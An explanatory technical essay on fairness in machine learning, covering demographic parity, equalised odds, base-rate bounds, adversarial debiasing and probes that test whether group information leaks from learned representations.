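For numerical outcomes such as income in dollars, the corresponding lower bound on the mean squared error is ρ²·Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between Y and A. If the correlation is 0.5, the error is at least a quarter of the variance of Y. The bound requires only that knowing R does not change the expected value of A, and it is exact when the features follow a Gaussian distribution.

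Real labels are rarely a fixed function of X, so parity can add less error than these formulas suggest. If X contained nothing about repayment, for example, parity would add no error. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the exact minimum error under parity for noisy labels and any number of groups and classes, assuming a randomised classifier that receives A. This minimum is the solution to a Wasserstein barycentre problem, which seeks the single distribution that all the groups' distributions can reach with the least total movement.

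Using a representation to reach parity can cause a further loss. McNamara and colleagues define the *cost of mistrust* as how much the best available trade-off between fairness and accuracy worsens when a user must work from R instead of the original data. They show that this cost is zero if the encoder merges only people whom the best direct classifier would treat alike, and positive if it merges people whom that classifier would treat differently. A company that trains its own final model can avoid the cost by constraining the model directly, but a data holder who does not trust the recipients does not have that option.

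### How a network reaches parity

In the lender's three-valued representation, the "unclear" applicants in group 0 are good payers and those in group 1 are not. An encoding based only on ability to repay could not produce this pattern, so the lender's encoder has to use the applicant's group or features that stand in for it.

When base rates differ, only an uninformative predictor can satisfy both parity and equalised odds, so any informative predictor with parity must treat equally creditworthy people differently depending on their group. The debiased model in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues did this by giving different predictions to people with the same measurement.

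Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for this behaviour in image classifiers that did not receive the sensitive attribute. They chose 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "young". For each pair, they trained networks with a penalty for the parity gap at twelve different strengths. They then tested how well a linear classifier could recover the protected attribute from the last layer.

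Stronger pressure towards parity made the protected attribute easier to recover in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was the label "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, recovery accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%. Networks trained on relabelled data, in which the two groups had more similar shares of positive labels, showed the same pattern.

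A recoverable attribute need not affect decisions, so Lohaus and colleagues tested whether it did by building a second model with one output for the target and another for gender. A weighted sum of the two outputs reproduced the fair network's decisions about as well as retraining that network from a new random start. The researchers then replaced each person's gender output with the median for the other gender. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. Because they made the swap in the reconstruction, not the original network, the result is strong evidence about the overall pattern but cannot prove that gender decided a particular person's outcome. Few decisions changed where training had only reduced the parity gap from 0.15 to 0.10.

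These networks were trained with a penalty on their outputs, not an adversary on R. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their findings to carry over to fair representation learning, where the final layer should contain no information about the group. They leave open whether earlier layers contain any. The argument from base rates suggests that the encoder must still respond to group-related features somewhere if R is to be both independent of A and informative about Y, even if the final layer hides the group.

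United States law restricts *disparate treatment*, meaning different treatment because of group membership. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, bans different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks that in effect apply such cut-offs are likely to be unlawful in many settings, even if they never receive the group attribute as an input, and call for legal reform to permit such networks. European Union law allows more latitude.

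### If the recorded labels are wrong

The base-rate bound counts any disagreement with a recorded label as an error, even when the label is wrong. Suppose 500 people in group 1 would repay, but the lender's records show only 200 because they wrongly list the other 300 as defaulters. A predictor that matches the true outcomes approves 500 people in each group, so it satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes. Its error rate against the records is 0.3 in group 1, exactly the minimum the bound allows. A predictor that matches the records instead has no measured error but rejects 300 people who would repay.

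The real floor is the difference between the true base rates. If group 1's true rate were 0.3, the floor would be 0.2, not 0.3. Correcting the records can also raise the floor. If the lender had instead under-recorded repayment in group 0, whose true rate was 0.6, the floor would be 0.4.

In McNamara's criminal justice example, earlier risk assessments guide heavier policing of some populations, which can distort the records of who reoffends. Equalising outcomes may then stop an algorithm from perpetuating the distortion. McNamara also sets out the opposing view, that an algorithm should predict the world as it is, and that a perfectly accurate prediction is not unfair just because the groups really differ.

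Part of this dispute is factual, but the training data cannot settle it. The recorded base rates look the same whether group 1 defaults more often or the lender misrecords more of its repayments. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as an audit of a sample of accounts. Labels can also be accurate and still reflect a history of disadvantage. In that case, both the defaults and the loss of accuracy in the bound are real, so the case for parity has to be that equal outcomes are worth that loss.

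Even if the records are wrong in the way that supporters of parity suspect, equal approval rates correct only the number of approvals and do not identify which people were wrongly recorded as non-payers. To approve 500 people in group 1, the lender must add 300 of the 800 recorded non-payers. Of those 800, 300 would really repay. If the lender picks at random, only about 112 of the 300 people it adds would repay. It then makes about 188 bad loans and refuses about 188 people who would have repaid, for a true error rate of about 0.375, which is worse than the 0.3 from following the faulty records. Parity reduces real errors here only if more than half of the added approvals go to people who would repay, which requires features that distinguish them even though the labels do not.

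## Independence within each outcome class

When base rates differ, a representation that records the label accurately also gives a clue to group membership. Class-conditional independence permits this clue but no other. For every set S of representations and each label y, it requires that

P(R ∈ S | A = 0, Y = y) = P(R ∈ S | A = 1, Y = y).

*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) expresses the condition as I(A;R|Y) = 0, meaning that once the label Y is known, R gives no further information about the group A. R and A can still be correlated, but only through Y, so R carries no more information about A than Y does.

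If R is independent of the group given Y, every head that receives only R satisfies equalised odds. The argument is the same as for parity, applied within each label. A head's true positive rate in a group is its average approval probability over the members with Y = 1, and its false positive rate is the average over those with Y = 0, so neither rate depends on the group. Conversely, as with parity, if every head satisfies equalised odds, R is class-conditionally independent.

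Independence within each outcome class allows the ideal representation, R = Y, which marginal independence rules out, so the base-rate bound no longer forces any errors. Zhao and colleagues also prove that when R meets this condition, any head on it has a parity gap of at most |π₀ − π₁|.

### Adversaries that use the label

An adversary that receives only R pushes the encoder towards the wrong target. If the lender's encoder reached R = Y, such an adversary would predict that people who would repay belong to group 0, and the encoder could improve its objective by recording repayment less accurately. To enforce class-conditional independence, the adversary has to compare people with the same label.

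One way to enforce independence within each outcome class is to give a single adversary both R and Y. Its lowest possible loss is then H(A|R,Y), and the condition holds when this equals H(A|Y), the lowest possible loss when predicting the group from the label alone. For the lender, H(A|Y) is 0.642 nats, so that is the baseline for the adversary's loss, rather than the 0.693 nats of a coin toss.

A method's adversary does not always match its definition of fairness. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) defines a fair representation as one that is independent of group within each outcome class. Its method, FairTFM, trains one model to make predictions for many different tables, using labelled rows from each as examples. But the adversary is not given a person's label when it predicts their group, so the training objective favours marginal independence,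 which is independence from group overall.

Another way is to train a separate adversary for each label. Zhao and colleagues do this with the objective

min over f and g, max over h₀ and h₁: BER(g(R), Y) − λ · [BER₀(h₀(R), A) + BER₁(h₁(R), A)].

BER here is the *balanced error rate*, the false negative rate (FNR) plus the false positive rate. BER₀ and BER₁ are this sum for the adversaries h₀ and h₁, computed only on people with label 0 and label 1 respectively. An adversary that always identifies the group correctly scores 0, and one that gets no information about the group from R scores 1. Since error counts give no useful gradient, training replaces them with cross-entropy and weights each class by the inverse of its frequency. Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 700 would repay and 1,300 would not, so a mistake about someone who would repay counts 1.86 times as much as a mistake about someone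 who would not.

The balanced error also controls how errors differ between groups. Under equalised odds, a group's error rate is π·FNR + (1 − π)·FPR, so

|e₀ − e₁| = |π₀ − π₁| · |FNR − FPR|.

With the lender's FNR of 0.2 and FPR of 0.1, the difference is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which matches the groups' error rates of 0.15 and 0.12. The groups' error rates are equal when FNR equals FPR, even if neither is zero.

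Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants labelled by whether they reoffended within two years. On Adult, the strongest setting cut the difference between the groups' error rates from about 0.12 to almost zero, but accuracy fell substantially. Only a quarter of the people in Adult have a positive label, so weighting both classes equally moves the model far from the lowest overall error. On COMPAS, where 47% of labels are positive, the method lost less accuracy than the methods it was compared with. When the head was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, separate adversaries also reduced the equalised-odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR's single adversary did. The two methods also used different loss functions for the adversary, so the effect of the second adversary cannot be isolated from this comparison.

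### Which criteria exclude each other

The lender with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups approves 45% of group 0 and 24% of group 1, so parity fails. Among approved applicants, 400 of 450 (89%) in group 0 would repay, compared with 160 of 240 (67%) in group 1, so approval is also weaker evidence of repayment in group 1.

The odds that an approved person would repay equal the group's base-rate odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. The lender's ratio is 8. Group 0's odds are even overall and 8 to 1 among approved people, while group 1's are 1 to 4 overall and 2 to 1 among approved people. Because the ratio is the same in both groups, the odds among approved people can match only if the base rates match or the lender approves nobody who would default.

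This conflict became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups (Matsui Smola and Smola, *The Pokémon Theorem*, 2026).

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that each pair of criteria conflicts when labels are binary and base rates differ. For scores, *equal predictive value* means that people with the same score are equally likely to have a positive label, whichever group they belong to. Calibration by group is the special case in which that likelihood equals the score.

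| Criteria required together | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Marginal and class-conditional independence | Only a score with no information about Y |
| Class-conditional independence and equal predictive value | Only a score that determines Y perfectly |
| Marginal independence and equal predictive value | No score |

The first result comes from splitting each group by label. Under class-conditional independence,

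P(R ∈ S | A = 0) − P(R ∈ S | A = 1) = (π₀ − π₁) · [P(R ∈ S | Y = 1) − P(R ∈ S | Y = 0)].

Marginal independence makes the left side zero for every S, so R must have the same distribution for both labels.

The other two results follow from facts about calibration. Let v(s) be the share of people with score s who have a positive label. Under equal predictive value, v is the same function in both groups, so v is a score calibrated by group, and its average in each group is that group's base rate. Marginal independence would make these averages equal, but the base rates differ. Under class-conditional independence, v has the same average in both groups within each label, so v must be a perfect score by the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

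The first conflict depends on Y having only two values. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues) incorrectly extends it to any number of classes with unequal base rates. Suppose that in group 0, 400 borrowers default, 200 pay late and 400 pay on time, while in group 1, 300 default, 400 pay late and 300 pay on time. A lender that approves no defaulters, a random half of the late payers and everyone who pays on time approves 500 people in each group. Its decisions satisfy parity, give people with the same outcome the same approval rate in both groups, and are still informative about the outcome.

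A yes-or-no decision can also satisfy equalised odds when the representation behind it does not. Suppose the lender gives applicants in group 0 a score of 0.89 or 0.18 and those in group 1 a score of 0.67 or 0.05. Each score is the share of people in that group with the same decision who would repay. These scores are calibrated by group, and a cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the decisions that satisfy equalised odds. But every score reveals the applicant's group, so, as with parity, equalised odds is guaranteed only at that cut-off.

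From the first conflict, Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that fair and informative features are impossible when base rates differ. The conclusion holds only for someone who needs both kinds of independence at once. They also show how much a partial compromise can retain. For yes-or-no decisions, their bound in each group is

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + equalised-odds gap) / |π₀ − π₁|,

where the equalised-odds gap is the larger of the groups' differences in TPR and FPR. The lender is exactly at this limit, since 0.21/0.3 = 0.7. It could halve its parity gap and keep equalised odds by rejecting a random half of applicants unseen, but this would halve TPR − FPR as well.

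### Both kinds of independence on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of independence on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets were Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census (predicting high-level occupation), Taiwanese credit records (predicting default) and Communities & Crime (predicting whether a US community has a high violent crime rate). The X-ray tasks were to detect oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The groups were defined by sex, except in COMPAS, which compares Black and white defendants, and Communities & Crime, which splits communities by the Black share of their population.

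To vary the base rates, the researchers used four versions of each tabular dataset: unchanged, with equal base rates, and with 50% or 75% of the positive examples removed from the group that had fewer. For the X-rays, they removed half of the positive images of women. They altered the training and test data in the same way. Across several constraint strengths, network sizes and feature sets, and three random seeds, they did 1,800 tabular runs and 60 X-ray runs. The main results come from fair normalizing flows, which are encoders with computable densities, rather than from adversarial training.

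The table shows the results under the strongest constraint, with half of the positive examples removed. Each cell lists the results for ordinary training, marginal independence and class-conditional independence, in that order. AUROC here measures how well the model predicts the label.

| Task | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
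| Dutch census | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| Oedema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

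The Dutch data show the conflict most clearly. Marginal independence cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and greatly reduced accuracy. Class-conditional independence kept nearly all the accuracy but left the parity gap almost unchanged. On all seven tasks, marginal independence also widened the gap in positive predictive value (the share of positive predictions that are correct). On the Dutch data, this gap rose from 0.27 to 0.63 under marginal independence and to 0.34 under class-conditional independence.

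On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, however, marginal independence reduced the equalised-odds gap. The theory allows this, since it rules out only a gap of zero for an informative model with exact parity. In the oedema test data the base rates differ by about 0.10, so if a model's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 0.5, exact parity requires a gap of only about 0.05. Marginal independence at half strength reduced the gap more than full strength did, from 0.10 to 0.02 for oedema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for cardiomegaly.

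A likely reason is that ordinary models often give positive predictions more readily in the group with the higher base rate, even among people with the same label. Pressure towards parity first shrinks this difference and then reverses it, because exact parity requires that group to have a lower true or false positive rate than the other. Removing only some of the group information can therefore improve equalised odds even when removing all of it would harm them. This may also explain how Kenfack and colleagues used an adversary that is not given the label to reduce gaps in parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity by 32–75% relative to the strongest model without fairness training.

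Communities & Crime is the only dataset that did not benefit from class-conditional independence. Its equalised-odds gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues point to the small sample. The test set has only 400 communities, and the gap's standard deviation across seeds was 0.16, so this result is weak evidence either way.

The choice of cut-off also weakens the case for class-conditional independence on the remaining tabular data. The gaps in the table use a cut-off chosen on validation data to maximise TPR − FPR. At the common cut-off of 0.5, both kinds of independence gave the same equalised-odds gap on Adult (0.06), Taiwanese credit (0.02) and COMPAS (0.05), partly because the marginal models predicted few positives. On the Dutch data the difference remained large, at 0.22 against 0.02.

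The paper also reports inconsistent figures for class-conditional independence on Adult. The main results give an average equalised-odds gap of 0.08, but the seed-by-seed results range from 0.41 to 0.48. The comparison of cut-offs also gives 0.08, so the seed-by-seed results may describe different models. If the seed-by-seed results are right, class-conditional independence produced a larger gap on Adult than ordinary training did. The contrast on the Dutch data holds either way, because the seed-by-seed gaps there are only 0.06 to 0.07.

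None of the main models achieved exact independence, and the X-ray models were furthest from it. On the tabular data, the strongest probe for the group had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 after marginal training, and 0.53 to 0.57 within a label after class-conditional training. On the X-rays, the corresponding ranges were 0.62 to 0.64 and 0.59 to 0.62, down from 0.98 with ordinary training, while adversarial methods left much more information about sex.

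A developer who controls the final model can constrain its score and leave R unconstrained. On the Dutch data, matching the groups' score distributions within each label gave an equalised-odds gap of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.88. Matching only the average score within each label left the gap between 0.05 and 0.08, no better than the 0.05 from ordinary training, because the distributions still differed in shape.

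### When base rates change

The two kinds of independence also respond differently when base rates change after training. Suppose the distribution of features for each label within each group, P(X | Y, A), stays the same. With a fixed encoder, P(R | Y, A) then stays the same too. If this distribution was equal across groups before the change, it is still equal afterwards, so class-conditional independence and equalised odds still hold.

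Marginal independence concerns a mixture of these distributions:

P(R ∈ S | A = a) = πₐ · P(R ∈ S | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − πₐ) · P(R ∈ S | Y = 0, A = a).

The weights change when πₐ changes. In the lender's three-valued, marginally independent representation, everyone in group 0 marked "yes" or "unclear" would repay, and nobody marked "no" would. If a downturn lowers this group's base rate from 0.5 to 0.4, its counts of "yes", "unclear" and "no" change from 200, 300 and 500 to 160, 240 and 600, while group 1's stay the same. A head that approves "yes" and "unclear" then approves 40% of group 0 but still approves 50% of group 1.

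The lender with equalised odds would keep its true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.1 through the same downturn. In group 0, its approval rate would fall from 45% to 38%, and the share of approved applicants who would repay would fall from 89% to 84%.

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) derive when parity could survive a change in base rates. A group's approval rate is linear in its base rate, with slope TPR − FPR. Parity therefore holds both before and after the change only if the change in base rate times the slope is the same for every group, which would be a coincidence for an informative classifier.

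In one team's simulations, the equalised-odds gap stayed near 0.03 as base rates changed, while the parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. Parikh and colleagues trained models with equal base rates and tested them on increasingly unequal ones. The parity gap of the marginal models rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while the equalised-odds gap of the class-conditional models fell from 0.05 to 0.03. Both teams designed the base-rate changes to keep P(X | Y, A) fixed, so their results confirm the algebra but cannot show how often P(X | Y, A) stays fixed when base rates change in practice.

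### Sicker patients with the same label

A label such as "has the disease" covers both mild and severe cases, and the mix can differ between groups. Parikh and colleagues warn that class-conditional independence then hides a real medical difference. Suppose each group has 100 patients with the disease, of whom 20 are severe in group 0 and 60 in group 1. A representation that recorded severity would have different distributions among the sick, which the condition forbids. The encoder can drop severity altogether or distort it, for example by marking 40 patients in each group as "high":

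| | Severe, marked high | Mild, marked high | Severe, marked low | Mild, marked low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Group 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Every patient in group 1 with a high mark now has severe disease, but only half of those in group 0 do, and 20 severely ill patients in group 1 look mild. The base-rate bound applies again, with severity as the label. The share of severe cases differs by 0.4 between the groups, so the two error rates for severity must sum to at least 0.4, as they do here. Losing this information about severity may not matter if every patient with the disease receives the same treatment, but it could be dangerous if the hospital uses R to decide whom to treat first.

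Enforcing equalised odds can also make a model miss more sick patients. Suppose a model finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones in both groups. Its true positive rate is 0.67 in group 0 and 0.81 in group 1, where a larger share of sick patients have severe cases. Equalised odds therefore fails, even though the model treats equally sick patients alike. The developer could close the gap by finding more mild cases in group 0, but training could also close it by detecting fewer cases in group 1, for instance by missing 17 of the 60 severe cases there instead of 3.

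If the records include severity, the developer can split the label into healthy, mild and severe and require independence within each class. R may then keep the difference in severity, although each class has fewer examples to train on. If nobody recorded severity, the adversary cannot distinguish a real difference in illness from unwanted information about the group.

A change in the mix of mild and severe cases can also remove the protection that equalised odds has against changing base rates. Suppose both groups have 40 mild and 60 severe cases, so the same model has a true positive rate of 0.81 in each. A screening programme then finds another 100 mild cases in group 1. The true positive rate there drops to about 0.71, and equalised odds fails even though the model has not changed. Parikh and colleagues suggest updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of a changed base rate, but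 new criteria may also change the mix of cases that count as sick, in which case P(X | Y, A) does not stay fixed.

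## Whether the information has really been removed

The guarantees of parity and equalised odds hold only if the encoder actually reaches independence. It is weak evidence of independence that the training adversary ends up doing no better than chance, though developers often rely on it. The encoder changes R at every training step, so the adversary has to keep relearning where the groups lie. After training, R stays fixed, and anyone who has it can train a new classifier on it, with any architecture and for as long as they like. Such a classifier is called a *probe*, and the information about A that it recovers is called *leakage*.

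### Fresh probes after adversarial training

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave the first clear demonstration that adversarial training can leave sensitive information in a representation. They trained classifiers on tweets against an adversary that tried to predict a demographic attribute of the author, such as race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy on held-out tweets fell to chance, but a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output predicted the attribute from the same data well above chance. They found the same result across tasks, attributes and datasets. After trying several ways to strengthen the adversary, they advised against relying on adversarial training to make a representation independent of a sensitive attribute.

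The same problem appears in a recent paper, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers predicted the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary tried to identify each sample's sex, tissue, measuring platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. Its loss still rose and then levelled off, as a developer would hope, but a new logistic regression recovered the attributes from the finished representation. Recovery mostly declined as the adversary's weight increased, though not steadily, and the signal remained detectable.

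Logistic regression outperformed the multi-layer adversary despite being a simpler model, because it had a fixed target. Paul and colleagues suggest that it may also have succeeded because some attributes are correlated with age, so R cannot lose them entirely and still predict age well.

Adversarial training may remove information only from the vector the adversary was trained on. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to summarise hospital stays while an adversary tried to predict the patient's recorded race from one internal vector, the model's state at the end of the prompt. The accuracy of new probes on that vector fell towards 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five equally common groups. Probes predicted race much more accurately from another vector in the same model, the average of its states over the whole prompt. An audit therefore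 has to test the vector that an organisation will store or release.

On chest X-rays, adversarial training removed very little information about the patient's sex. In an appendix to *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh and colleagues report training detectors for oedema and cardiomegaly against the adversary of Ganin and colleagues, and against a version that takes the label into account. They tried eight adversary strengths with five random seeds. Probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 after ordinary training. Yet one of the oedema detectors had an equalised-odds gap of only 0.033. A small fairness gap is therefore no evidence that R has lost the attribute, and some gaps shrink only because the diagnoses get worse.

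### What a single probe can miss

Parikh and colleagues also compared 51 configurations of adversarial and other methods on the oedema task. The table shows a selection of them, with the range across each method's settings. A good method would have a high AUROC for oedema and an AUROC near 0.5 for sex.

| Method | AUROC for oedema | Probe's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.840 | 0.961 |
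| Ordinary training with a compressed R | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
| Penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Linear erasure after a nonlinear transformation | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| Obliviator, a nonlinear erasure method | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |
| Same output for everyone | 0.500 | 0.502 |

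The methods that came closest to removing information about sex also lost accuracy on oedema. Compression had no fairness objective, yet it reduced the AUROC for sex to as low as 0.554. A drop in leakage after adversarial training may therefore be partly due to a smaller representation rather than the adversary. Each configuration had only one seed, and Parikh and colleagues warn against reading the results as general limits of the methods.

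In the linear erasure row, linear probes scored near chance, while nonlinear probes reached the values shown. This can happen if, for example, R consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, whose signs always match in group 0 and always differ in group 1. Both groups have the same averages, so logistic regression predicts group no better than chance and R has linear guardedness, but checking whether the signs match reveals everyone's group.

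The tests of FairTFM leave similar questions open. Kenfack and colleagues probed representations for an income prediction task in Alabama. The probe predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.783 from the raw inputs, 0.746 from a comparable model without fairness training, and 0.542 from FairTFM at its strongest setting. They call the probe linear but identify it as XGBoost, which combines decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. A linear probe could have missed a pattern like the matching signs. If the probe was XGBoost, the evidence is stronger, though it still comes from one family of models.

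Either way, the reported probe did not compare people with the same label, which their definition of a fair representation requires. The 0.542 is also an average over gender, race and age, so one of the three may be easier to recover than the average suggests.

### Why a deterministic network may keep everything

Cerrato and colleagues give a more basic reason to expect leakage. They consider a network with no randomness, in which each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and passes every resulting number through an activation function such as tanh or the sigmoid. Suppose each layer is one-to-one, so that different inputs always produce different outputs. Then at every layer

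I(R;A) = I(X;A),

whatever the training objective.

The proof takes X to be discrete so that it can compare entropies. Each value of R comes from exactly one value of X, so X and R determine each other. Therefore H(R) = H(X) and H(R,A) = H(X,A). Subtracting H(A) from both sides of the second equation gives H(R|A) = H(X|A). Since I(R;A) = H(R) − H(R|A), and the same formula holds for X, I(R;A) = I(X;A).

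Training can still make the information harder to extract. Suppose the encoder multiplies the column that records sex by 0.0001. An adversary with weights of ordinary size receives almost the same number for everyone and performs at chance. A probe that first rescales its inputs, as many standard programs do, recovers sex without error. Similarly, Cerrato and colleagues note that a classifier may predict A less accurately from R than from X even though the mutual information has not changed, because the encoder has moved the groups closer together.

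### Exceptions to the theorem

The theorem as stated requires only the activation function to be one-to-one, but the proof requires the whole layer, including its weights, to be one-to-one. A layer that gives a feature zero weight discards it, whatever the activation function. The weights can also cancel group information. This happened in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, where the debiased output depended only on u − A, the measurement minus the group. Their model was in effect a deterministic one-layer network with a sigmoid, and it removed all information about A even though A was one of its inputs.

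How often weights merge different inputs by chance depends on the data. If X has finitely many possible values, randomly chosen weights almost never map two of them to exactly the same point, even when R has fewer dimensions than X. A network for tabular data may therefore keep all the information in X unless training finds weights that merge some values. If X is continuous, a layer that reduces the number of dimensions must merge some inputs, and the important question is how much group information this destroys.

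An encoder can also give different people the same representation by treating the groups differently. Fair normalizing flows, which Parikh and colleagues used for their main results, give each group its own one-to-one encoder, so two people can share a representation only if they belong to different groups.

The common activation function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it is not one-to-one and can erase differences. But Cerrato and colleagues point out another obstacle. With discrete data, I(R;A) can take only finitely many values. It stays constant as the encoder moves two people's representations closer together and changes only when they coincide, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. The adversary's loss does have a useful gradient, but the encoder can do well against the current adversary by bringing groups close together without merging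 them.

Noise is a further exception, because a noisy encoder can produce the same R from different inputs. This protection may weaken if the same input is encoded repeatedly. In the X-ray comparison by Parikh and colleagues, a noisy encoder passed the test when they drew one representation per image (probe AUROC for sex of 0.50 to 0.54), but failed when they used the encoder's average output or drew several representations of the same image. Averaging n independent draws shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so a data holder who adds fresh noise at every request gradually reveals the information the noise hid.

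Computers also round numbers. In exact arithmetic, the sigmoid gives different results for 20 and 30, but in 32-bit arithmetic both results round to 1, as does the result for any input above about 17. A developer can use rounding deliberately by making R much coarser, for instance by rounding its values to zeros and ones or by replacing each person's values with the cluster they belong to.

### Eight methods and an automated search for leaks

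To see whether the theorem matters in practice, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a bank's marketing records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because they expected race to be hard to remove from the census data, where a linear model predicted it much less accurately than more flexible models did.

For each of 15 random splits, *When Adversarial Debiasing Works: The Conditions for Valid Fair Representation Learning* searched 100 combinations of settings, then retrained the method with eleven debiasing weights from 0 to 1. It passed the values from the last layer before the output to a program that automatically tries many kinds of classifier, with different settings and ways of preparing the data. The program trained on one part of the data and predicted A for the rest. The experiment took about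 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated classifier searches.

| Method | How it reduces group information | Type of representation | Prediction of A under strong debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalises mutual information | Random zeros and ones | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Same as BinaryMI, without sampling | Rounded | Near chance |
| VFAE | Matches the groups' distributions | Noisy | Near chance |
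| ICVAE | Penalises a bound on mutual information | Noisy | Near chance |
| Adversarial debiasing | Gradient reversal | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Matches the groups' distributions | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Collects group information in one number and sets it to zero | Deterministic | Often well above chance |
| Prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | Equalises prototype use between groups | Deterministic in the software tested | Often well above chance |

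The results match the theorem's predictions. The most informative comparison is between BinaryMI and its variant DetBinaryMI, which differ mainly in whether the network samples its zeros and ones at random. Both worked, so rounding can be enough without random sampling.

The theorem explains only part of the failure, though. When Cerrato and colleagues repeated adversarial debiasing with ReLU, to which the theorem does not apply, the method still did not consistently remove the information. Their tuning may have contributed, because they chose each method's settings for accuracy on the label with debiasing switched off, then kept those settings at every debiasing weight. Settings chosen this way may work poorly with an adversary.

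The eight methods differed far less in the fairness of their decisions. On COMPAS, adversarial debiasing gave the best trade-off between accuracy and parity, even though its representation still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak head may explain this. If A and Y are correlated, a head that predicts Y poorly will tend to treat the groups similarly, whatever R contains.

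### Information that the model contains but does not use

A probe can also succeed when a model has learned only its task. Suppose the lender's encoder reaches the ideal R = Y, so R records only whether an applicant would repay. A probe that guesses group 0 for those who would repay and group 1 for the rest is right about 500 of the 1,000 people in group 0 and 800 of the 1,000 in group 1. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, although R contains no information about group membership beyond what repayment reveals. The same happens when a scan reader records only the signs of a disease that is more common in one sex. If both groups repaid at the same rate, the lender's probe would score 0.5 on the same encoder. As Parikh and colleagues observe, whether a probe can decode A depends on the people in the test as well as on the model.

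A probe can recover A perfectly from R even if the model doesn't use A. This happens, for example, when R contains a credit score and A, but the head gives A zero weight. The reverse holds for the simulated model based on u − A, which uses A for every prediction although no probe can recover the group from its output.

To find out whether a model uses A, researchers have to change A and observe the prediction. Lohaus and colleagues did something close to this when they swapped the gender outputs in their reconstructed networks. Such a change is hard even to define for medical images, because changing a patient's sex would also change the anatomy in the scan. Parikh and colleagues warn that the answer depends on which features the researcher holds fixed.

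Which question matters depends on the aim. If a data holder releases R, the harm is that others can decode A from it, whether or not the original model used A. A hospital that keeps its model in-house has more reason to care about the predictions, and reducing every probe's accuracy to chance may remove features it needs for diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate and fair prediction requires, rather than removing all of it.

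*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe is likely to rely partly on features other than the attribute it is meant to detect, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose one number in R records sex and another records occupation, which is correlated with sex. Whatever weight the probe gives the first number, it can reduce its loss further by giving some weight to the second, so training tends to produce a probe that uses both.

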